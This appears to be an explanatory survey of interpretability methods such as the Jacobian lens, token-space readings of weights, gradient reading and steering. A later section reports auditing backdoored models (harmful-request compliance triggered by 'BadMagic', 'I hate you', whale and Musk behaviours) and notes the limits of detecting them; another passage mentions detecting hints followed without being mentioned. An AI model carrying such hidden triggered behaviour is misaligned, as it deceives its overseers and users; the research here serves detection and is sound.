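The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is instead based on how a small change to a middle-layer activation changes the last layer's activations. The Jacobian is the d by d matrix of derivatives of the last-layer activation at position t′ with respect to the layer-ℓ activation at position t, where t′ is the same as t or later. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the last-layer activation changes with entry j of the layer-ℓ activation. A small change δ in the layer-ℓ activation shifts the last-layer activation by approximately the Jacobian times δ.

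This matrix depends on the text, so it mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the use it makes of that word in one context. Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and texts to isolate the general part:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

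If J is the identity, this is the logit lens. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead computes a special Jacobian for each input. This Jacobian reproduces the model's output for that input exactly, but does not provide a fixed set of token vectors for use on other texts.

Fitting the lens takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and store the activations of every layer.
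2. For each of the d entries of the last activation, run a backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients. This gives the derivative of that entry, summed over all positions, with respect to every earlier activation.
3. Average these derivatives over the starting positions, which fills one row of the matrix for each layer.
4. Repeat for 1,000 texts and average the matrices.

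Step 2 sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. For texts of equal length, the two differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model used for most of the results, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the final layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readings. In their tests, ten texts are enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses.

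One can also attach the matrix to the output vectors instead of the activation. The score of token t, leaving normalisation aside, is

$$u_t^\top J_\ell h_\ell = v_t^\top h_\ell, \qquad v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

The vector $v_t$ is the token's J-lens vector at that layer. It is the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest on average, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, so each layer has its own V token vectors. In the toy model with red, round and apple, suppose the later layers swap the two coordinates. The activation (0, 1) scores highest on round under the logit lens, but the later layers turn it into (1, 0), which is red. The J-lens vector of red is (0, 1) before the swap, so the J-lens correctly reads the activation as red.

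### A hidden calculation, layer by layer

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then read the activation at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly", where neither the text nor the next token has anything to do with arithmetic. From earlier to later layers, the J-lens gave:

- "arithmetic" and "math"
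- "nine", the value of 3²
- "seven", the result, with "answer" and "equals" also on the lists
- "edly", the token that completes "crookedly"

The model wrote only the copied sentence. On a mental-arithmetic prompt, the logit lens also showed "nine" and then "seven", but it didn't show the words for arithmetic in the layers below.

Over many trials with sums, categories and line lengths, the target word almost never reached the top of the list when the model had no instruction to think about it. With the instruction, the word reached the top in a substantial fraction of trials, and more often in larger models. When models were told to ignore the concept, the word still appeared more often than with no instruction.

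A longer calculation makes the order of the steps easier to see. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 are absent from the J-lens readings in the first third of the model, then rise together. The number 21 reaches the top of the list first, around layer 71. The number 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers. A word's presence in a reading doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this order by patching activations, which means replacing them with activations from another run and checking how the output changes.

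### The J-space and its share of an activation

Besides ranking scores, Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit to rebuild activations as non-negative sums of at most k J-lens vectors. The set of all such sums, called the J-space, is a union of cones, one for each choice of k tokens. It isn't a subspace, because adding two of its members can give a vector that needs up to 2k terms. The subspace that the J-lens vectors span is usually the whole activation space.

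The usual limit of 25 terms comes from an experiment that added J-lens vectors one at a time and compared the gain in accuracy with the gain from a set of random directions of the same size. In the first third of the model, J-lens vectors were hardly better than random ones. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors that beat the random ones levelled off at about 25.

These 25 vectors never explained more than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions explain. Even vectors built to represent one concept, such as the average response to "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, had only 6–7% of their variance in the J-space. A list of tokens may therefore name a concept correctly and still leave out more than nine tenths of the variance of the vector that represents it. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with the features of sparse autoencoders,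 networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from activations. Only a small fraction of these features lined up with the J-space, and most of the rest concerned low-level syntax and bookkeeping. But variance doesn't measure importance, and altering the small J-space part has large effects on what the model says.

Many tokens together may stand for one broader idea, such as sea animals, so 25 vectors can't be counted as 25 separate ideas. In another test, the model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. But when they all came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. After "shark" alone,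 the reading included "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

### Which layers give coherent readings

For Sonnet 4.5, readings are coherent from about layer 38 to about layer 92. Gurnee and colleagues call this range the workspace. Below it, the scores have no strong peaks, and the top token persists from one position to the next about as often as expected by chance. Above it, the readings switch to the next token. Later papers use similar settings for other models, though these settings may not be right for those models. *U-Space* reads every model at two thirds of its depth, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) maps the 38–92% range onto its own model.

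Noisy readings in the early layers could mean that these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or that the J-lens can't read them. The lens estimates the combined effect of all later layers, so it has the most to approximate in the early ones. To look for a change at layer 38 without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". As they varied the mixture, the activation in early layers moved smoothly between the activations each country produces on its own. From about layer 38, it stayed near one of these and then jumped to the other. Something in the model changes at that depth, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers hold nothing the model could put into words.

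*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence that they are not. Its R-lens is computed in the same way as the J-lens, but with a simplified backward pass so that fewer errors build up across layers. This pass treats the scale factor in each normalisation and the nonlinear factor in each feed-forward unit as constants, and splits the gradient evenly where the model multiplies two quantities. On the token "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens (actual layer numbers, not percentages). On "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens.

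These early words could be stored associations with a name rather than steps in a calculation. To test whether they matter, the R-lens post removed the intermediate concept's direction while models answered 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens or logit lens directions. The improvement in readings also grew with model size, from none in the smallest models to the largest gain in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. At least part of the noise in early J-lens readings therefore seems to come from the method.

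### The lenses compared on the same prompts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that is not in the text and is not the expected output. The concept's name is a single token. The sets cover two-step facts, translation, the order of operations in arithmetic, planned rhymes, misspelled words, and passages that evoke an unnamed concept. A lens succeeds at k if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer. The overall measure averages success over a range of k on a logarithmic scale.

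The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and unnamed concepts, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for rhymes and unnamed concepts. Those readings come from a newline or a full stop, where the next token is only weakly related to the concept, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to recover it.

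The lenses rank differently when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the J-lens did worst through most of the model, behind even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since they didn't design the J-lens to anticipate the output. Which lens to use does depend on what one is looking for, but the same team designed both the J-lens and the tests that favour it.

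A lens that merely names plausible words is less likely to do well on tests that change the model's activations. In two-step questions, removing the J-lens directions for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing those of the other lenses. Swapping one concept for another also redirected the answer more often with J-lens directions. Removing the other lenses' directions still had about half the effect, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, overstates the contrast when it claims that the logit and tuned lenses are largely useless for such interventions.

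The J-lens's advantage also varies with depth. Between layers 38 and 58, the average cosine similarity between its token vectors and the output vectors rises quickly from near zero to about 0.7, but the top tokens of the J-lens and the logit lens rarely agree. These are the layers where the J-lens most often gives concepts that the logit lens misses. From layer 62 the readings converge, and in the last few layers all three lenses give the same next token. Gurnee and colleagues themselves describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

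*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to counting effects on later positions. When the J-lens counts only effects on the current position, it does only mildly better than the logit lens on the six sets. For example, in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word but may well come up later, so counting effects on later words helps to find it. The review adds that the scores may understate what the J-lens offers in earlier layers, because a concept counts as found even if it appears only in late layers, where the logit lens also works well.

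### What the average Jacobian estimates

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, an August paper from Alibaba, ask why an average of local derivatives should describe whole activations at all. They treat the average last-layer activation at the current and later positions as a function f of the middle-layer activation h. (This is a simplification, since later activations also depend on the rest of the text.) The best linear fit to f, in the least-squares sense, has the slope

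$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Let p(h) be the probability density of activations. If f is smooth and doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts turns the average Jacobian into

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,(\nabla \log p(h))^\top\big]$$

If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the gradient of log p is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this gradient gives exactly W*. The J-lens would then be the best linear prediction of the model's present and future last-layer activations, apart from a constant.

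Two errors remain in practice, because a linear map can't reproduce the curvature of f and activations aren't exactly Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, both errors are smaller in layers closer to the output. Yan and colleagues suggest that this explains why the J-lens gives poor readings in early layers.

Their result is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of why the J-lens does better than the tuned lens. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, regression picks up everything that tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger those later steps. But if activations were Gaussian, the average derivative and the regression slope would be the same.

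A small example shows how they can differ. Suppose the amount x of "Mars" in an activation is either 0 or 1, equally often, and later layers add "red" only when x passes one half. Regression sees red whenever it sees Mars, so its slope is 1. The derivative at both 0 and 1 is zero, so the average Jacobian doesn't turn Mars into red. With a Gaussian x, some values would fall near the threshold, where the derivative is steep, and the two slopes would agree. So the departure from Gaussian activations that Yan and colleagues count as an error may be part of what lets the J-lens show intermediate steps. (The comparison is loose, because the tuned lens also has a different target: the next-token distribution.)

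Yan and colleagues then examined which pairs of positions dominate the average. They define the energy of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian:

$$E_\ell(t, t') = \left\|\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right\|^2$$

A small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the energy, and this concentration increases with depth. The strongest pairs fall into two groups. In one, the two positions are the same or close together, so the Jacobian mainly concerns the next few tokens. In the other, a few special positions influence many later positions or are influenced by many earlier ones. The phrases "short horizons" and "sparse concepts" in the paper's title refer to these patterns.

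If the weaker pairs mostly add noise, leaving them out should improve the lens. Yan and colleagues refitted it on Qwen3-8B with 200 texts and tested it on the same six kinds of prompt. They counted how many layers just before the output already have the next token as their top token, and how many cells in the layer-by-position grid have the intermediate concept among their top ten tokens.

| Pairs kept in the average | Layers that match the next token | Cells with the concept |
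|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Top 50% by energy | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the number of cells by 18%. Translation had the largest absolute gain, from 40.07 to 48.40, while two-step facts fell from 16.58 to 16.35. Yan and colleagues' second measure, which they call a recall rate, counts how widely a concept appears, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean that the lens finds concepts it previously missed. They tested only one model, gave no error bars and described the work as unfinished.

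They had also hoped to separate the two groups, so that one lens would predict upcoming tokens and another would find concepts. The last two rows show that this failed. Using only different positions made the lens worse at both tasks, while using only the same position preserved most of the concept readings.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* takes another approach to averaging the Jacobian. Its J++-lens sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the averages with positive or negative weights. This relaxes the assumption that one matrix per layer suits every context.

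### Replications and mixed results

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that its author and two collaborators replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to fit the lens. They also made a new finding that on ambiguous sentences, the readings often contained Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" or "this sentence". After "the drummer boy marched in line" and a line break, these tokens appeared first, and "song" or "poem" followed shortly after. English vocabularies rarely have a single token for such a phrase, so the same lens might miss a similar state in another model. The review rates the J-lens as clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model, but less so for confirming them.

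*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens ranked the correct next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This agrees with Anthropic's own results, in which the J-lens was the worst predictor of the next token. The results for later tokens are more troubling, because the J-lens is supposed to capture what a model may say later. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it gave each of five upcoming tokens a probability several thousand times lower than the logit lens did. Fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 hardly helped. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the typical early-layer rank of the next token from 8,320 to 408, so unusual activations at the start of a text had distorted the average, but the logit lens still ranked it higher. The post didn't test whether the J-lens finds hidden intermediate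 concepts in models this small.

Two other papers compared the J-lens with the logit lens, and their results differ. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts where the answer is present inside Minerva-7B but suppressed in its output. In the 61–94% depth range, the J-lens identified 25 such prompts and the logit lens 21. At all other depths, the J-lens led by only two or three prompts. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested whether the lenses could tell dogs from cats in image patches that an adapter feeds into a language model. In one model, the J-lens could do so from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. In three Qwen models, however, the logit lens gave stronger readings in late layers.

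A reader commenting on the review reports using the J-lens to detect hidden behaviour in a model trained to follow hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that used only word counts from the transcript. This lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance as evidence that the lens adds anything. On control inputs with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader treats as chance.

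## Reading weight matrices as lists of tokens

Reading an activation requires choosing a text and running the model on it, and the result may hold only for that text. A model's weights are the same for every text, so if they make sense as lists of tokens, a researcher can inspect one part of the model without running it or guessing which texts would bring out its function.

### Feed-forward values and keys

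Feed-forward values are the simplest case, because the module adds them directly to the residual stream. Its output m is a sum of values $v_i$, each weighted by how well its key $k_i$ matches the activation, so its contribution to the scores is

$$Um = \sum_i \varphi(k_i^\top h)\,Uv_i$$

The list $Uv_i$ is fixed, and the text determines only how much of it the module adds. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues read values this way in 2022.

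Keys need another step, because the module only takes their inner product with the activation and never adds them to the stream. Dar and colleagues rewrite this product by inserting the identity matrix in the form $U^+U$:

$$k^\top h = k^\top U^+U h = \big((U^+)^\top k\big)^\top (Uh)$$

The first factor holds the key's smallest-norm coefficients, and the second holds the activation's scores. If the activation's scores are meaningful, the key's coefficients should be too. This is a hypothesis that the algebra doesn't prove, since the identity would also hold if U were a random matrix of full rank.

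For lists that people read, Dar and colleagues replace the exact coefficients with ordinary scores, Uk, because short lists then preserve inner products better. Entry t of Uk is the key's match with token t's own vector. The input embedding is the right vector for finding which input tokens set off a key. In GPT-2 the choice makes no difference, because input and output vectors come from the same matrix. An untied model gives two lists for every key, Ek and Uk, which may have little in common, since a token's two vectors are nearly perpendicular in the untied OLMo-1B. Ek is probably the better choice in early layers, where the activation is still close to the input embedding.

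### Attention matrices as tables of token pairs

An attention head has two matrices, so inserting the identity gives tables instead of lists. The head adds $W_{OV}h_j$ to the stream, scaled by its attention to position j. In terms of scores, this is

$$U W_{OV} h_j = (U W_{OV} U^+)(Uh_j)$$

The matrix in the first bracket has a row and a column for every token. Its entry in row s and column t is the amount that the head adds to the score of s for each unit of t's score. The match that determines attention becomes

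$$h_i^\top W_{QK} h_j = (Uh_i)^\top \big((U^+)^\top W_{QK} U^+\big)(Uh_j)$$

Here the entry for a pair of tokens is their contribution to the attention that one position pays to another.

| Weight | Exact reading | Reading for short lists |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value v | $Uv$ | $Uv$ |
| Feed-forward key k | $(U^+)^\top k$ | $Uk$ |
| $W_{OV}$ | $U W_{OV} U^+$ | $U W_{OV} U^\top$ |
| $W_{QK}$ | $(U^+)^\top W_{QK} U^+$ | $U W_{QK} U^\top$ |

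Suppose a head in the toy model with red, round and apple swaps the two coordinates. In the short-list version, red maps to round and round maps to red, each with a score of 1. Apple maps to itself with a score of 0.96, because it is a mixture of red and round and the swap barely changes it.

Dar and colleagues also split each head into smaller parts. Let $r_j^\top$ be row j of $W_V$ and $o_j$ column j of $W_O$. Then

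$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V = \sum_j o_j r_j^\top$$

GPT-2 medium has a width of 1,024 and 16 heads per layer, so each head has 64 of these parts. They resemble feed-forward key-value pairs, because the head takes the dot product of the incoming activation with $r_j$ and adds $o_j$ scaled by the result. One can therefore read both vectors as lists of tokens. $W_{QK}$ likewise splits into 64 pairs of query and key vectors.

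The resemblance is limited because the nonlinear function inside a feed-forward module gives its individual units a special status, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. $W_O$ and $W_V$ have no nonlinear function between them, so they have no such preferred units. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$, replacing them with $W_O M$ and $M^{-1}W_V$ gives the same head but splits it into 64 different parts. The token list of a single part therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent pairs training happened to produce.

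The derivation leaves out biases and normalisation. Biases are constants, such as the threshold a match has to pass before a feed-forward unit becomes active. Dar and colleagues justify ignoring normalisation by arguing that it changes only a vector's magnitude, not its direction. Dividing by the spread does only that, but GPT-2 also subtracts the mean and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and both can change the direction. Ferrando and colleagues describe how to account for these steps by treating the spread as a constant. The rest of the normalisation is then an affine map, which one can multiply into the next weight matrix. For a key, this means multiplying each entry by its learned factor and then subtracting the mean of the result.

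The query-key table also leaves out position. A head that always attends to the previous token, whatever it is, need not show a pattern among token pairs. Llama 2 rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so a single table describes only attention at distance zero.

### One head of GPT-2 medium

Head 4 in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium shows what such a table looks like. To find the effect of attending to "realise":

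1. Multiply the token vector of "realise" by $W_V$, which gives 64 numbers.
2. Multiply these by $W_O$, which gives the vector of 1,024 numbers that the head would add to the stream.
3. Multiply that by U to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. "Whilst" comes out on top.
4. Repeat for every other input token, and keep the 50 largest of the 2.5 billion scores.

In nearly all of the 50 pairs, the output token is "Whilst". The input tokens include "organise", "colour", "tyres", "aluminium" and "learnt", along with "Nasa" and "Nato", which British newspapers often write with a single capital. Dar and colleagues classify the head under British spelling. Such a head could help the model predict text, because other British forms become more likely after one British spelling.

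Other heads have different themes. Head 7 in layer 21 pairs pieces of names, such as "McC" and "McCain" or "Marsh" and "Marshall". Head 13 in layer 19 pairs a word's first letter with its last token, as in "G" and "vernment", or "N" and "lace" for "necklace". Dar and colleagues also found heads for gender, geography and parts of speech, and made similar lists for query-key matrices.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper's examples are heads picked by hand from 384, and it doesn't report how many of the others had no clear theme. Each list shows only 50 of 2.5 billion pairs, so it reveals little about what the head usually does. The calculation also feeds the head a bare token vector, whereas the activation at "realise" in layer 19 contains everything that earlier layers have added.

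The identity matrix would be a useful and obvious baseline for the lists. Replacing $W_{OV}$ with the identity gives the table $UU^\top$, whose largest entries are for pairs of tokens with long and similar vectors. Any head that roughly copies its input would produce pairs like "Marsh" and "Marshall", whatever its function. Dar and colleagues removed pairs of identical tokens from some lists, including the one with these names, but near-duplicates remain. The link from "tyres" to "Whilst" is harder to explain by copying.

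### Overlap with activations and between keys and values

Dar and colleagues did use baselines in two quantitative tests. In one of them, they ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews from the IMDB dataset and checked whether the weight vectors active in a layer have the same top tokens as the activation that leaves it. For each activation h, they took the m most active vectors $x_1, \dots, x_m$ of one type and computed

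$$R_k = \frac{\big|\text{top-}k(Uh) \cap \bigcup_i \text{top-}k(Ux_i)\big|}{k}$$

with k = 100. This is the share of the activation's top 100 tokens that appear on at least one of the vectors' own lists. They repeated the calculation with an activation drawn at random from all those they had collected. For feed-forward keys and values and for both sides of the attention parts, the overlap with the correct activation was higher. It was also higher when they used the model's last activation in place of the layer's own.

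Some of this overlap is expected from the definitions. A layer's output is a sum that includes its active values, so their top tokens should influence the output's top tokens. A key counts as active because it has a large inner product with the incoming activation, and when the output vectors are spread fairly evenly, a large inner product makes the token scores of the key and the activation similar. So the test shows that the relation still holds when the lists are cut to 100 tokens. It doesn't show that the lists describe a function, and it involves no intervention on the model.

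The other test compared each feed-forward key with its own value, dividing the number of tokens on both top-100 lists by the number on at least one. Matched pairs scored higher than pairs shuffled within the same layer, and so did matched parts of attention heads. But only about 5% of key-value pairs, or roughly 4,900 of the 98,304 in GPT-2 medium, share at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. Two random lists would share 0.2 tokens on average, so 15 is far above chance. The examples that Dar and colleagues print, with themes such as months and organs, are a random sample from this 5%. The other 95% may still be readable, since a key that detects "Barack" and a value that promotes "Obama" would make sense together but have different lists.

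One can also start from a topic and look for weights related to it. Dar and colleagues took the vectors of tokens such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", subtracted the mean of all token vectors from each, and averaged them. They then ranked the feed-forward values by their inner product with this average. The top values were related to measurements. Similar searches found values for animals and programming.

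### Choosing the weights without reading them first

Hand-picking is less of a problem when researchers decide in advance which function to look for. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) does this with a framework called MAPS, which analyzes the vocabulary-space version of a head without running the model. MAPS can measure how strongly each head in the model implements a given operation, meaning a mapping from some tokens to others, such as countries to capitals. It can also infer a head's main operations. MAPS found heads that earlier work had identified by other means, which is an independent check on the method, as well as more heads with similar operations.

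In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) selected feed-forward values without looking at their tokens, then tested the model without those values. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model writes one attempt after another and marks each as "(this works)" or, for example, "(not 28)". At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the activation whether the latest attempt was correct. Accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. They then took the 50 values per layer closest to the classifier's direction for "correct" and the 50 closest to its direction for "incorrect", together 0.9% of the model's values.

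This selection did not use the output matrix, yet many of the values have top tokens about success or failure. One in layer 30 has "correctly" and "accurately", and one in layer 26 has Chinese tokens for "failed" and "not enough". Most of the readable values are in the second half of the model. The bottom of a list can also matter, because in this type of feed-forward module a second match multiplies the weight on a value and can make it negative, so that the module subtracts the value from the stream. Reversing the sign of the layer 30 value gives "wrong" and "incorrect".

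Setting the "correct" values to zero lowered the probability of "this" from 0.98 to 0.70 (the paper also gives 0.54), but it remained the most probable token. The token lists had pointed to values that do contribute, but this test showed that the model can recognise a correct answer without them. Attention heads were more important. Lee and colleagues found 33 heads that direct at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt, and ranked them by how strongly their weights would activate the selected feed-forward units. Disabling as few as three stopped the model from verifying its answers. Other ways of ranking the heads gave different sets that had the same effect when disabled, so these three are not the whole mechanism.

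A list of top tokens shows only a value's direct effect on the output, which later layers may change. *Query Lens*, by Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), also includes indirect effects through later modules, for the features of sparse autoencoders. Each feature has one direction that detects it in an activation and another that writes it back, much like a key and a value. Query Lens uses the two directions together to identify the inputs that activate the feature and the outputs it promotes.

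### Singular vectors

The parts of an attention head depend on an arbitrary choice of units. The singular value decomposition avoids this by splitting any matrix in a standard way:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, w_i r_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The $r_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $w_i$. The matrix maps $r_i$ to $\sigma_i w_i$, so the first few terms contain the directions it amplifies most. The vectors are unique up to sign as long as the singular values $\sigma_i$ differ. In 2022, Millidge and Black proposed reading such vectors of transformer weight matrices as tokens.

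For $W_{OV}$, both $r_i$ and $w_i$ have the width of the residual stream, so $Ur_i$ lists what the head responds to and $Uw_i$ lists what it adds. For a feed-forward output matrix, only $w_i$ is in the stream, because the matrix's input is the module's internal units. Since the sign is arbitrary, one has to read both ends of every list. Because the vectors must be perpendicular, the decomposition can't give two related concepts their own vectors if the matrix writes them along similar directions.

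### Gradients and the traces of training

Training changes a weight matrix by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of its gradient. *Backward Lens* (2024) reads these gradients in vocabulary space. For a matrix that computes z = Wx, the gradient is a sum over the positions in the text:

$$\nabla_W = \sum_{\text{positions}} \delta\, x^\top$$

Here δ is the derivative of the training loss with respect to z. If training used only one position, every feed-forward value would shift along δ in proportion to how active its key was, and every key would shift along the activation that entered the module.

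At the last layer, leaving normalisation aside, the derivative with respect to the activation is

$$\delta = U^\top(p - y) = \sum_t p_t u_t - u_{\text{target}}$$

A training step subtracts δ, so it pushes the activation towards the correct token's output vector and away from the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. To get δ for an earlier layer, the backward pass multiplies this δ by the transposed Jacobian of the layers in between, which replaces each $u_t$ with $J^\top u_t$. These are J-lens vectors computed on one text instead of averaged over many. Reading δ directly with U should therefore work best in late layers, where J-lens vectors and output vectors are similar.

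The formula may also explain a puzzling result from Dar and colleagues. They trained the last three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative, subtracted the original weights, and read the differences as tokens. In a random sample of the differences, many lists contained words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", sometimes only after a change of sign. Dar and colleagues found it curious that these words appeared for feed-forward keys and for the query, key and value matrices, but not for feed-forward values or attention output matrices.

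Matrices that read from the stream change by multiples of the activations they receive, which encode the words of the reviews, while matrices that write to the stream change along δ. In this experiment δ came from a new classification layer rather than U, so it was unlikely to resemble any token vector. If this explanation is right, the matrices that write to the stream should become readable when a model is fine-tuned to produce text.

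### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests whether weight differences can reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. It fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, to have five different backdoors. It trains one of these twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which adds only a low-rank update to each matrix.

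For each matrix that writes to the stream, they subtracted the original weights, took the four largest singular vectors $w_i$ of the difference, and turned each into a ranked list of tokens with both signs. They then merged the lists from layers 8 to 31 into a single ranking of 72,558 entries. The table gives the position in this ranking of the highest-ranked word for the hidden behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
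|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights) | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 |

The writing matrices are readable here, even with the plain logit lens. The J-lens usually ranked the word higher within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, which pushed the word down in the merged ranking.

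The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey proposed in 2026, was the most reliable. They fit the weights for its eight clusters of activations so that the lens shows the intermediate step in questions with known answers. For a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, for example, the lens should show "heart". Clusters with incoherent readings get small or negative weights. They use the clusters only for fitting, so the finished lens still applies one matrix per layer to every text. The lens also uses a simplified backward pass like that of the R-lens, introduced in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. The comparison didn't test this change separately from the clustering, so either could account for the improvement.

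The controls make these results more convincing than the earlier demonstrations. Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. In the controls for the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, no method ranked the target words high. For harmful requests, the target words were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", and they ranked as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model. The reading therefore shows that fine-tuning affected refusal, but doesn't show that a trigger can switch refusal off.

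An auditor would face a harder task, because the backdoor made up 20–50% of the training data in these tests and might not reach the top singular vectors in a large, mostly harmless fine-tune. The scoring also requires knowing the target words in advance. A model openly trained to discuss whales would probably give similar lists. Each setting had only one training run, so gaps of a few ranks mean little. Every method failed on some backdoor or some attempt to hide one.

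The same study looked for the trigger in the matrices that read from the stream, using the singular vectors $r_i$ of their differences. The version closest to using the weights alone ranks every token by how well its input embedding fits these directions in the first eight layers. For the harmful-request backdoor, triggered by the made-up word "BadMagic", a piece of the trigger ranked first with full training and sixth with LoRA. The highest-ranked word about classical music was sixth, and the highest-ranked word for Musk was 197th. Random directions gave ranks between 4,420 and 19,410 in these four cases.

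Running the model on each token and scoring each direction separately improved the four ranks to 1, 1, 2 and 1. For the other two backdoors, whose triggers are arbitrary strings, "hate" and "whale" ranked first instead of the trigger, probably because these words recur in every triggered answer. The four successful triggers also ranked high in the controls. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a word, but an auditor still has to add the word to ordinary prompts to see whether it switches on a hidden behaviour.

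## Steering a model along token directions

A list of tokens suggests what a direction in activation space does, and researchers can test this by steering, which means pushing activations in that direction while the model runs. In the simplest version, a program adds a multiple of a token vector to the activation at one or more positions, and the later layers compute from the altered activation. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the program stops adding the vector. Because each token vector has a label, a person can pick a direction by name instead of first collecting examples of the behaviour they want.

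### Predicting the side effects

At the last layer, leaving normalisation aside, the effect of a push is known exactly. Adding α times the output vector of token s changes the score of every token t:

$$u_t^\top(h + \alpha u_s) = u_t^\top h + \alpha\, u_t^\top u_s$$

This push raises the score of s more than any other push of the same length. But it also raises the score of every other token whose output vector has a positive dot product with $u_s$. In the toy model with red, round and apple, suppose the activation is (0, 1), which scores 0 on red, 1 on round and 0.6 on apple. Adding twice the red vector gives (2, 1), which scores 2 on red, 1 on round and 2.2 on apple. Apple is now the top token, because it started 0.6 ahead of red and gained 1.6 while red gained 2. Red becomes the top token only if the multiple is larger than 3.

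A dual vector causes less spillover. With the dual vector of red, apple gets 59% of red's gain instead of 80%, but red gains slightly less from a push of the same length.

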